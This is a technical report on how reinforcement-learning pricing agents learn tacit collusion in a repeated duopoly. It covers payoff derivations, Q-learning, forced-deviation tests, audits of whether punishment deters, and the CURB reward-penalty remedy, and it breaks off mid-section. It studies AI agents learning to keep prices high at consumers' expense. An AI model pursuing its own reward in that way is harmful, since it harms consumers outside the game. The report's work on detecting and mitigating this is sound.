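# How training changes create or break tacit collusion among reinforcement learning agents

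## The pricing game, the learning agents and the measures of collusion

Tacit collusion occurs when firms, or the programs that set their prices, keep their payoffs above the competitive level at someone else's expense, without communicating and without any agreement. Economists long treated it as a question about people, but it became a question about machine learning too when sellers began using reinforcement learning software to set prices. Such a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and learns to repeat those that earned high rewards. Two of these programs, each rewarded only for its own firm's profit, can arrive at high prices by trial and error.

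Competition law can do little about tacit collusion because, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, it typically targets explicit agreements, and tacit collusion involves none. Evidence from real markets is sparse. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, cite a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations, where margins rose in local duopolies once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. But people outside the firms usually cannot see how such software learns, let alone retrain it with one element changed. Researchers therefore run simulations, many of which use the same game.

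### The duopoly and its payoffs

The game is a repeated Bertrand duopoly, in which two firms selling similar but not identical products compete on price. In each round, both firms set their prices at the same time, customers respond, and each firm collects its profit. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) calls this the canonical repeated pricing game and uses it to test language models as well as older learning algorithms.

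Customers follow a logit rule, a smooth formula in which a cheaper product takes a larger share of the market but never all of it. Firm $i$ sells to the share

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

of customers and earns $\pi_i=(p_i-c)\,q_i$. Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $a=2$ is the quality of each product, and $c=1$ is the cost of making one unit. The last term in the denominator, with $a_0=0$, stands for customers who buy nothing. The number $\mu=0.25$ measures differentiation: the smaller it is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper firm. Firms discount the future by a factor $\delta=0.95$, so that a profit of 1 in the next round is worth 0.95 now.

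The rest of this report relies on two benchmark prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. At the Nash price, neither firm can gain by changing its own price in a single round. Under logit demand, a firm that raises its price slightly loses customers at the rate $q(1-q)/\mu$. Balancing that loss against the extra margin on the remaining customers gives $p-c=\mu/(1-q)$. When both firms satisfy this condition, each charges about 1.473 and sells to 47% of customers. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. An owner of both products would be hurt only by customers who leave altogether, not by those who switch between the two, so the condition becomes $p-c=\mu/(1-2q)$. This gives a price of about 1.925, with each firm selling to 36% of customers. Han (2025), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, reports the same two prices. *Domination-Avoiding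 Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) has an equivalent formula for the Nash price, but uses $\mu$ for the sensitivity to price, so the usual 0.25 becomes 4.

If each firm could choose only between these two prices, its profit per round would be:

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Firm charges 1.925 | 0.118 | 0.337 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, a firm earns more by charging 1.473 than 1.925, whether its rival charges 1.473 (0.223 against 0.118) or 1.925 (0.368 against 0.337). But both firms earn more when both charge 1.925 than when both charge 1.473.

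The table doesn't show how customers are affected. When the price rises from the Nash level to the monopoly level, the share of customers who buy something falls from 94% to 73%. Consumer surplus falls from 0.715 to 0.327, using the usual measure for logit demand, which in this game is $\mu\ln(1+\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu})$. Customers lose 0.388 per round, and the two firms together gain 0.229.

Cooperation between agents in the pricing game harms consumers, who are not players in it, so here it counts as a failure. In the social dilemmas that research on learning agents usually studies, mutual defection is the failure, and a training method succeeds if self-interested agents learn to avoid it. Sivachandran and Paleja define collusion as agents sustaining payoffs above the Nash level while the welfare of a third party falls below its own Nash level. The agents can face the same problem in both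 settings, so methods carry over from one to the other, sometimes with unwanted results. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018 to improve cooperation in social dilemmas, adds a term to an agent's reward for differences between its payoff and the payoffs of others. Han reports that it leads to prices above the competitive level in the pricing game. Han's own method changes which past experiences an agent learns from, and it can push two tabular learners either towards high prices or towards the Nash price and below, depending on the sign of one coefficient.

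### How patient the firms must be

A firm that undercuts its rival gains now and can lose later only if the rival reacts. The simplest reaction to analyse is a grim trigger, in which both firms charge 1.925 until one cuts its price, and then both charge 1.473 for ever.

A firm that keeps to the monopoly price earns 0.337 in every round, worth $0.337/(1-\delta)$ in total. If it cuts, it earns some larger amount $D$ once and 0.223 in every round afterwards, worth $D+0.223\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

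$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{D-0.337}{D-0.223}.$$

With only the two prices in the table, $D$ is 0.368 and the threshold is about 0.21. This makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it is, because the best reply to a rival charging 1.925 is about 1.66, not the Nash price. This smaller cut still wins 62% of customers and earns 0.412, while the rival's profit drops to 0.201. With $D$ at 0.412, the threshold rises to about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues give about 0.40 for the same calculation.

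Either way, with a discount factor of 0.95, punishment need not be permanent, or even long, to make a price cut unprofitable. The best cut gains a firm 0.074 in the round when it is made. One round at the Nash price, followed by a return to 1.925, costs the firm 0.115 a round later, or 0.109 after discounting. The economist Dilip Abreu's general rule, as Sivachandran and Paleja restate it, is that the gain from a deviation must never exceed the loss from the punishment that follows. This must hold during the punishment as well as before it, or the threat is not credible.

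None of this predicts what learning agents will do. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) makes this point using the folk theorem, the classical result that sufficiently patient players who observe each other can sustain many different outcomes, including high prices. The theorem shows that such arrangements would be stable, but economic theory gives little guidance on whether a given learning rule will ever find one.

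### Q-learning, exploration and replay

Most of these experiments use the Q-learning rule. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every combination of a state $s$ and an action $a$. This number is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted profit from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as it can afterwards. In the standard set-up, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 states with 15 actions each, so the table has 3,375 entries.

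After every round the agent changes one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

The bracketed term is the profit the agent just earned plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, often 0.15 in this literature, sets how far the old estimate moves towards that target.

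The worked payoffs show how such a table can deter a price cut without any explicit code for a threat. Suppose both agents charge 1.925, and one agent's table gives continuing at that price a value of about 6.75, which is 0.3375 divided by 0.05. By chance, the agent tries 1.66 and earns 0.412. If the rival ignores the cut, the next state is also worth 6.75, so the target for cutting is 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.75, or 6.82. This is higher than the value of cooperating, so the agent will cut again. But if the rival has learned to respond to a low price by charging the Nash price permanently, the next state is worth only 4.46. The target for cutting then falls to 4.65, and the agent returns to 1.925. Any deterrent comes from the value the agent has learned for the state that follows the cut.

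These chance experiments come from the exploration rule. Under $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, an agent picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the price with the highest value in its table. The usual schedule lets $\varepsilon$ decay as $e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ counts rounds. With $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, a common choice, an agent still picks at random two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2% of the time after a million.

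Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single agent in a fixed environment if the agent explores enough. This guarantee doesn't hold in the pricing game, because each agent's environment includes a rival that is also learning and exploring. Researchers can't know in advance whether two Q-learners will converge, so they run simulations to find out.

A table is impractical when there are many states, and learning is slow even when there are few, because each update changes only one entry. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value for every action. Training reduces the squared gap between the network's estimate and the same kind of target as before, but an older copy of the network supplies the future value in the target. This copy is updated only occasionally, so that the target does not shift with every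 step. The networks used in this game are very small; Han's has one hidden layer of 32 units.

A DQN stores each transition (the state, the price charged, the profit and the next state) in a replay buffer, and at each step learns from a small batch drawn from it. Han keeps 2,000 transitions and draws 16 at a time; Sivachandran and Paleja keep 10,000 and draw 32. The standard method draws uniformly at random, which makes better use of scarce experience and breaks up the correlation between one round and the next. If the rival is also learning, however, it may no longer respond as it did in older transitions. The choice of what to store and replay therefore affects which rival behaviour the agent learns from, so the buffer is one place where a designer can intervene.

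### Measuring collusion

The standard measure of the outcome is the collusion index, which some papers call the profit gain or profit ratio:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^{N}}{\pi^{M}-\pi^{N}}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after training, $\pi^{N} = 0.223$ is the profit at the Nash price, and $\pi^{M} = 0.337$ is the profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion.

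Because profit is flat near the monopoly price, the index overstates how far prices have risen toward it. If both firms charge 1.70, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, the index is about 0.71. Small positive values can occur without collusion. The 15-price grid does not contain the exact Nash price, and Calvano and colleagues note that firms that merely round it up to the next price on the grid score about 0.12. Untrained agents playing purely at random score 0.38 in the 33-price version of the game used in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026).

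A more serious limitation is that the index measures only profits, not strategy. Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, and Pai and colleagues complain that machine-learning papers often apply it to any price above the competitive benchmark. Agents can also charge too much because they have learned badly. The distinction matters in practice because a firm would presumably replace a pricing program that earned less than it could, but has no reason to change one that is already close to its best response.

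The forced-deviation test checks directly whether agents punish a price cut. The experimenter freezes two trained agents, so that they no longer learn or explore, and lets them play until prices settle. The experimenter then forces one agent to cut its price for a single round, usually to the price that maximizes its profit in that round. Both agents then return to their learned policies, and the experimenter records prices until they settle again. If the rival responds by cutting its own price and both prices later climb back, the pattern looks like punishment and forgiveness. The experimenter can also add up the discounted profits of the agent that was forced to deviate, to check whether the cut would have been profitable.

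As a control, Arslan and colleagues run a second copy of the market from the same settled state with no forced cut, and they measure the rival's response as the difference between the two. They also subtract the part of the response that is unrelated to punishment, because a firm can follow a price cut without any threat in its policy. In the worked game, a firm that simply made the best one-round reply to its rival's last price would charge 1.66 against a rival at 1.925, and 1.55 against a rival that had dropped to 1.66.

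### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues combined these elements in a 2020 paper, and nearly all later work on training changes starts from their design. Earlier simulations, notably Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 study of a Cournot market, had found that Q-learners earned high profits. Those simulations looked mainly at outcomes, while Calvano and colleagues examined the strategies the agents learned.

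Two tabular Q-learners played the duopoly described above, with 15 prices running from a little below the Nash price to a little above the monopoly price. Each agent's Q-table started with the profits it would expect against a rival pricing at random. The experiments covered 100 learning rates from 0.025 to 0.25 and 100 rates of exploration decay over a similarly wide range, with 1,000 sessions for every combination. A session ended when neither agent's preferred action had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Almost all sessions met this criterion, typically after several hundred thousand rounds or more.

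Across that whole grid, the average index lay between 70% and 90%. (Han quotes 60% to 90%, which is wider than the paper's own range for the baseline game.) At the setting the authors studied most closely, a learning rate of 0.15 and the decay rate given earlier, it was 85%. In about a quarter of sessions, both agents charged the same constant price. In the rest, their prices differed, cycled, or both.

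Along the path they actually played, the agents were close to optimal. In about half of these sessions, each agent's policy was an exact best response to the other's, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of the profit it could have earned. Off that path, in states the agents seldom visited, exact best responses were rare. This matters because a threat to punish a deviation applies off the path, but even there the average loss was under 2%.

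The forced deviations produced the paper's best-known result. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the most common price among sessions with a single common price, the rival responded to a forced cut by lowering its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. Prices then rose gradually and, in most cases, returned to their starting level within five to seven rounds. The agent forced to cut its price earned 3% to 4% less discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases. The textbook grim trigger strategy, in which punishment is permanent, never appeared. The paper's explanation is that agents that explore this much keep undercutting each other by accident, so a pair that could not forgive would soon be trapped at low prices.

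High prices survived most changes to the market. The index fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was 76% when one firm's cost was half the other's, and 80% or 70% under random demand shocks, depending on their size. Collusion weakened most when a second or third firm entered and left the market at random, with the index below 60% and many price cuts becoming profitable. These checks matter because the baseline game is unusually simple. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, object that most theoretical work on algorithmic collusion assumes demand without noise, a condition no real seller faces. Slow learning is another weakness, as the 2020 paper concedes. If a round lasted a few minutes, convergence would take years.

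Calvano and colleagues' best argument that the agents had learned strategies, rather than drifted upwards, came from removing the memory and concern for the future that punishment depends on. Agents with no memory of past prices cannot punish, and their index was only slightly above what rounding on the price grid produces. Punishment does not deter agents that ignore the future. As the discount factor was lowered, the index fell smoothly from over 80% to 16% at 0.35, just under the grim-trigger threshold. The fall began well above that threshold, so learned collusion needs more patience than the textbook calculation requires. Across the grid of settings, harsher punishment also went with a higher index, with a correlation of 0.76. They concluded that punishment kept prices high, but later authors have disputed this.

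## What keeps learned prices high

The main alternative to punishment as an explanation of Calvano and colleagues' results is that the learning process itself keeps prices high. Under this explanation, each agent misjudges what a lower price would earn, and would misjudge it even if its rival could not retaliate.

Which remedy works depends on which of these explanations is correct. Sivachandran and Paleja penalise retaliation in the agents' rewards, which can bring prices down only if retaliation was keeping them up. Updating an agent's estimates for every price after each round, including the prices it did not charge, corrects misjudgements. But an agent with accurate estimates still has good reason not to undercut a rival that punishes undercutting.

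Both mechanisms may exist, since Dou (2025) found each of them among simulated trading algorithms. In some markets, the algorithms learned a price trigger, a strategy that responds when an asset's price strays far from its expected collusive level. The paper proves that rational traders could not sustain collusion with such a trigger in markets with a lot of noise trading or very efficient prices. The algorithms still colluded in those markets because of a self-confirming learning bias.

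### Penal codes

In 1988 Abreu generalized the grim trigger to the simple penal code, which consists of one cooperative path and a separate punishment path for each firm. Each path lists every firm's price in each round. Firms begin on the cooperative path. If one firm alone departs from the current path, even during a punishment, all firms switch to the start of that firm's punishment path, regardless of the size or direction of the departure.

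The threats in such a code are credible if no firm can gain by departing once and then conforming, at any point on any path:

$$\pi_i^{\text{dev}}-\pi_i^{\text{path}}\;\le\;\delta\left(V_i^{\text{path}}-V_i^{\text{pun}}\right).$$

The left side is firm $i$'s gain in the round when it departs. On the right, $V_i^{\text{path}}$ is the firm's total discounted profit from the next round onwards if nobody departs, and $V_i^{\text{pun}}$ is the same total if its punishment starts then.

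In the pricing game, suppose firms charge 1.925 and respond to any departure with one round at the Nash price before returning to 1.925. At a discount factor of 0.95, this punishment makes even the best price cut unprofitable. No firm can gain by departing during the punishment round either, because the Nash price is its best reply. Therefore, no firm gains by departing after any history of prices, as long as the discount factor is above about 0.65. Permanent punishment works down to about 0.39, so shorter punishments require more patient firms.

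Punishment can also occur when nobody has cheated. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learners in a market where either a rival's deviation or weak demand could cause a low price. The agents learned price wars that began harshly and then faded. Both deviations and bad demand shocks triggered these price wars, as one would expect from agents that cannot tell the two apart.

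### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how Q-learners can cooperate without being able to punish. Their agents don't remember past play, so each agent's table holds one estimate per action. In their game, two players each start with $2 and choose whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by $g$, which is between 1 and 2, and split equally. With $g=1.8$, each player ends up with \$3.60 if both invest and \$2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets \$1.80 and the other player gets \$3.80. Keeping the money (defecting) therefore pays \$0.20 more than investing (cooperating), whatever the other player does.

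The agents explore in 10% of rounds, choosing between the two actions at random, so each takes the action it currently rates lower in 5% of rounds. Their estimates then go through a cycle:

1. Both agents prefer to cooperate, and both earn 3.6. Whenever one of them experiments with defection it earns 3.8, so its estimate for defection creeps up and eventually passes its estimate for cooperation.
2. That agent now defects in nearly every round. The other agent is still cooperating and earns 1.8 instead of 3.6. Its estimate for cooperation falls fast, and it soon defects as well.
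3. Both agents earn 2. Each updates its estimate for defection in almost every round, so that estimate drops quickly.
4. The estimates for cooperation hardly move, because each agent now tries cooperation in only 5% of rounds. The estimate of the agent that defected first still reflects the period when the other one was cooperating too.
5. Defection falls below cooperation in both tables, and both agents go back to cooperating at nearly the same time.

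The agent that defected first never learns how little it would earn by cooperating alone, because the other agent returns to cooperation with it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because both learn from the same run of play. The payoffs in the two-price version of the pricing game have the same pattern. If only one firm leaves the monopoly price, it gains 0.03 and its rival loses 0.22. If both charge the Nash price, each earns 0.11 less than when both charge the monopoly price.

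Banchio and Mantegazza simulated 100 pairs at each of 11 values of $g$, for 100,000 rounds each. The agents settled on defection only when $g$ was low. A continuous-time approximation of the learning process gives the boundary. If two agents start with identical estimates, coupling is possible only when their exploration rate is below

$$\varepsilon(g)=1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At $g=1.8$ the boundary is an exploration rate of about 67%, far above the rates used in practice. At the usual rate of 10%, coupling is possible for any $g$ above about 1.1. Below the boundary, the agents' starting estimates determine whether they defect permanently or reach a state in which they cooperate at least half the time. The proof covers only agents with identical starting estimates, but similar cycles appeared in simulations where the estimates differed. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*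 (2023) also uses simulations to study agents that explore at different rates.

The underlying cause is that an agent learns faster about the action it prefers than about its other actions. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an agent that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns to play its dominant action, provided that the other players keep trying all of their actions. Synchronous updating, in which the agent also works out what its other actions would have earned, equalizes the rates. Dividing each update by the probability with which the agent chose that action also equalizes them, because it gives more weight to updates from rarely chosen actions.

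It is less clear that coupling explains the results in the pricing game. In the 2020 experiment, agents without memory scored barely above what rounding on the price grid produces, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's agents, also without memory, cooperated most of the time at high $g$. The experiments differ in several ways, including the number of actions (fifteen in the first, two in the second) and whether exploration fades, and any of these might explain the gap.

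Researchers also disagree about whether coupling counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion requires reward and punishment, so under it coupling is a mistake. Banchio and Mantegazza reply that a mistake this systematic should count, as should any scheme that provides incentives to keep prices above the competitive level. They also point out that coupled agents alternate between long runs of cooperation and short price wars, as a cartel that punishes would in a market where firms cannot observe each other's actions. An investigator could not distinguish coupling from such a cartel using price records alone.

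### What theory says about where learning leads

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023; published 2025) gives the agents one round of memory, which makes punishment possible. Both agents use the same Q-table (self-play). Only three policies are then consistent with their own learned values: always defect, grim trigger, and Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, is not among them. A fourth policy, lose-shift, matters only as a stage on the way to Pavlov.

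| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Lose-shift | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Only one defected | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Pavlov is a simple penal code. After a lone defection both agents defect for one round, and then they cooperate again. It can survive learning if exploration is low enough and

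$$\delta>\frac{r_{DC}-r_{CC}}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}},$$

where $r_{DC}$ is the payoff from defecting alone, $r_{CC}$ from mutual cooperation and $r_{DD}$ from mutual defection. This is Abreu's condition for a punishment that lasts one round: the gain from defecting must be smaller than the discounted loss. In the two-price pricing game the right-hand side is about 0.27.

Agents may not find a policy even if it would be stable. Bertrand and colleagues prove that two agents that begin by always defecting, and never explore, will reach Pavlov if their starting values are optimistic enough, meaning sufficiently higher than what their current policy earns. In the two-price game with a discount factor of 0.95, permanent defection is worth 4.46, permanent cooperation is worth 6.75, and alternating between the two, starting with a round of defection, is worth 5.58. The starting value of cooperating must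 therefore lie between 4.46 and 5.58 after a round of mutual defection, and between 5.58 and 6.75 after a round of mutual cooperation. The starting value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must also exceed that of defecting after mutual defection.

Both agents defect at first, and the value they assign to defecting after mutual defection falls towards 4.46. When it drops below the value of cooperating in that state, they switch to cooperating there. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is the lose-shift policy. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation then falls towards 5.58. Once it drops below the value of cooperating in that state, the agents cooperate in every round.

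The theorem requires more than optimistic starting values. The starting value of cooperating must also be higher after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection, so the theorem doesn't cover a table with the same starting values in every state, such as the one Calvano and colleagues used. In the paper's example without exploration, breaking any one of the conditions kept the agents from reaching Pavlov.

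Punishment also plays no part in this route to cooperation. Agents that share a table and never explore make the same move in every round, so they never reach a state in which only one of them has defected. The table entries that would make them punish a lone defector therefore keep their initial values. The final policy would deter defection, but the agents reach it through coupling, because two copies of one policy always make the same move.

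A second theorem allows for exploration. If the exploration rate and the learning rate are both small enough, the agents reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability. In the experiments, cooperation disappeared once the exploration rate reached 20%. Deep Q-networks played 500 iterations against a random opponent, then played themselves, and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. The main stated limitation is self-play, since both proofs depend on it. In simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, agents with separate tables moved between several strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

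Whether agents can learn the competitive outcome also depends on what they observe. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) studies actor-critic agents in a Cournot game, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. One component of each agent estimates the value of each action, and another shifts the policy towards the action with the highest estimate. The paper shows that the agents' long-run behaviour corresponds to the stable points of a differential equation, to which policies return after a small disturbance. If agents see only last period's market price, the payoffs of the one-round game determine whether they can learn the Nash equilibrium. With some richer observations, they never learn it and may learn a collusive equilibrium instead.

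The 2023 version of Possnig's paper explains why. When an agent changes its quantity, it also changes the odds of which state comes next. If those odds are sensitive enough to quantity, compared with the slope of the one-round best reply, small departures from the Nash equilibrium grow. In a simulation, agents that started close to the Nash equilibrium drifted to a collusive one, with low quantities in one state and high, punishing quantities in the other. The learning dynamics here lead to a punishment strategy, so the two explanations can both be true. Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for agents to learn Nash equilibria in a repeated Bertrand game, and applies them to two policies: limits on the data that pricing algorithms receive, and competition among the firms that supply the algorithms.

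Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, study how much of the folk theorem still holds when players use Q-learning or gradient learning instead of reasoning. Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning*, prove a result for potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentive to change action. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone, there is a non-zero chance that the players learn strategies that come close to those payoffs, provided they observe each other perfectly, remember enough, are patient enough and rarely make mistakes. Cartea and colleagues conclude that competition authorities are right to worry. But the chance may be tiny, and the theorem covers competitive payoffs as well as collusive ones.

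### Testing whether punishment deters

The forced-deviation test is still the best evidence for punishment in the pricing game, though doubts about it have grown. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports a version of the test in which prices returned to their old level after a forced cut, but some of the rival's moves along the way did not make sense as a strategy. The paper suggests that the agents may simply have learned to return to the usual price after a shock.

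Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, have examined this possibility most thoroughly. They trained 1,024 pairs of tabular Q-learners in the 2020 game, in eight batches of 128 runs, for two million rounds per pair. They then froze the tables and ran all their tests without exploration. On their index, which uses prices rather than profits, prices settled on average 0.669 of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, at about 1.775. If both firms charged exactly that, the profit-based index would be about 87%, close to the 85% that Calvano and colleagues reported.

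The forced price cut also gave the familiar result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and in 98% of pairs play returned to where it had been, after 4.7 rounds on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The deviating agent gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded much as it had to a price cut, lowering its own price from 1.78 to about 1.51 before both prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same game. The result doesn't rule out punishment, because under a penal code agents may respond to departures in either direction, as the audit concedes. It does show that an agent responds in much the same way whether or not the other agent's price change harmed it.

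The return to high prices is also weak evidence of punishment. Two frozen tables form a fixed rule that maps each of the 225 possible pairs of prices to the next pair, so play must end in constant prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of tables, play reached the same end point from every starting state, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Pairs of random tables, which contain no strategy, returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70% of trials and took about 14 rounds, compared with 99% and about 5 rounds for trained pairs. A single end point does not rule out punishment either, because Pavlov, which punishes, also returns to mutual cooperation from every state.

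Another check paired each trained agent with a scripted grim-trigger player that began by cooperating. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut it within four rounds, triggering permanent punishment. The agents also did not react consistently to a rival's price. The rank correlation between the rival's last price and the agent's next one averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, whereas the best one-round reply rises steadily with the rival's price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote working punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, so the table format was not the obstacle. The agents had never met a grim-trigger player, so their failure against one shows that what they learned does not generalise, but it is weaker evidence of what kept prices high between the original partners.

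The most direct test of deterrence is whether an agent could have earned more against its actual partner. If the partner's table is frozen, its next price depends only on the last two prices, so the agent faces a single-agent problem with 225 states. Dynamic programming finds the exact best policy for this problem, taking all the partner's reactions into account. Switching to that policy raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and only one pair had two such agents.

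This is consistent with the finding that a forced price cut loses money. In the standard test, the agent cuts its price once and then goes back to following its learned table, which gives poor prices for the rounds after the cut. An optimiser would plan those rounds too. This evidence suggests that the partner's response deters a poorly planned deviation but leaves better ones profitable, and that high prices last because neither agent ever tries the better ones.

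The audit's result is harder to reconcile with the near-optimal play that the 2020 paper reported along the agents' path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that paper's figures as measuring only the gain from changing one action and then returning to the agent's own policy. If that reading is wrong, the two papers disagree about the same game. Training may explain part of the difference, because the audit used a fixed number of rounds and regularly reset play to a random state. When five pairs were retrained for the audit under the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

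The stranger test measures whether an agent's collusive strategy works with a partner it did not train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs in 2,000 random matches, with learning still frozen. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4% of matches. The index was about as low, at 0.138, when the agents' original pairs had settled on the same price, so the fall was not due to strangers being used to different prices. Calvano and colleagues had tried a similar rematch in 2020 with learning switched on. Profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. The two results agree closely, since an average price at 0.134 corresponds to a profit-based index of about 0.22.

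The audit attributes these results to how exploration fades. As agents explore less, they visit fewer states, and the other entries in each table keep their starting values or reflect only a few visits. Playing with a new partner takes an agent into these largely untrained states. If this explanation is right, a finer price grid should weaken coordination, because agents have more states to cover in the same number of rounds. The index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

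Calvano and colleagues defended the punishment account in a 2023 paper that the audit discusses. They classed the collusion in their 2020 experiment as genuine because of how agents responded to deviations and because the collusion depended on the discount factor. They contrasted it with the spurious high prices that optimistic starting values can produce. The audit weakens the argument from deviations, but it kept the discount factor at 0.95 throughout, so it does not explain why prices in the 2020 experiment were lower when agents were less patient. It also covers only tabular agents in one market. It does not show that retaliation has no effect, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help to stabilise prices against simple one-round cuts.

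### Timescales and shared design

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026, *Management Science*) argues that even if Q-learners do learn punishment strategies, they may do so too slowly, and under conditions too artificial, to matter in real markets. The paper finds that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 200 rounds away is worth less than 0.004% of the same profit today, but learning takes hundreds of thousands of rounds.

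Den Boer and colleagues also object that competitors in the experiments all use the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same set of prices, and start at the same moment. The competitors keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Den Boer and colleagues argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise to this degree, which existing law already covers. They see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out an agreement or write collusion into the code. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that sellers use Q-learning much.

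*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) is the most direct reply on speed, although it answers a 2022 paper by den Boer and colleagues rather than the 2026 article. Frick replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks and sets prices on a continuous scale. What the algorithm learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it can explore more in states where it is less certain. It maximises average profit per round, so it needs no discount factor during training.

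The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 50,000 rounds. If firms change prices every hour, 50,000 rounds would take a little under six years and a million would take 114. Frick notes that margins in Germany's petrol market took a couple of years to rise.

The speed came with lower reliability. Across 100 runs the profit-based index averaged about 0.30, below the 0.40 that Frick gives as the benchmark for random pricing. A forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, but this is hard to read as a rate of collusion. The figure was higher, at 41%, after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash level and a cut had little to gain. Profitable cuts usually gained at most about 1%. Since Frick tested only single-round deviations, a best-response test like the one in the audit might find more profitable ones. Another neural-network method, proximal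 policy optimisation, raised the index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, but its agents charged high prices whatever the rival did.

The objection about shared design has no comparable answer. Bertrand and colleagues' proofs assume the most extreme form of shared design, in which both agents use a single table. Firms could avoid the wait while agents learn at live prices by training them in simulation first, but the stranger test suggests that agents trained separately would not collude once they competed with each other. They would have to relearn at live prices over tens of thousands of rounds, unless the firms had arranged to train them together.

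## Penalising retaliation in the reward

If retaliation keeps prices high, a designer could try to discourage it by lowering the reward of an agent that retaliates. In September 2026, Sivachandran and Paleja published a training method that does this, called CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection). CURB compares how an agent prices after its rival charges a low price with how it prices after its rival charges a high one, and lowers the agent's reward in proportion to the difference. It does not change the market or the prices the agents can choose.

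### How the penalty works

CURB keeps the last 500 rounds of prices and labels each of the rival's prices in that window as a defection if it is below the rival's median, and as cooperation otherwise. This rule does not require knowing the Nash or monopoly price.

CURB then counts how often the agent charged each price in the round after a cooperation and in the round after a defection. Suppose the agent used only three prices:

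| Agent's price | After cooperation | After defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 10% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1.70 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 1.93 | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |

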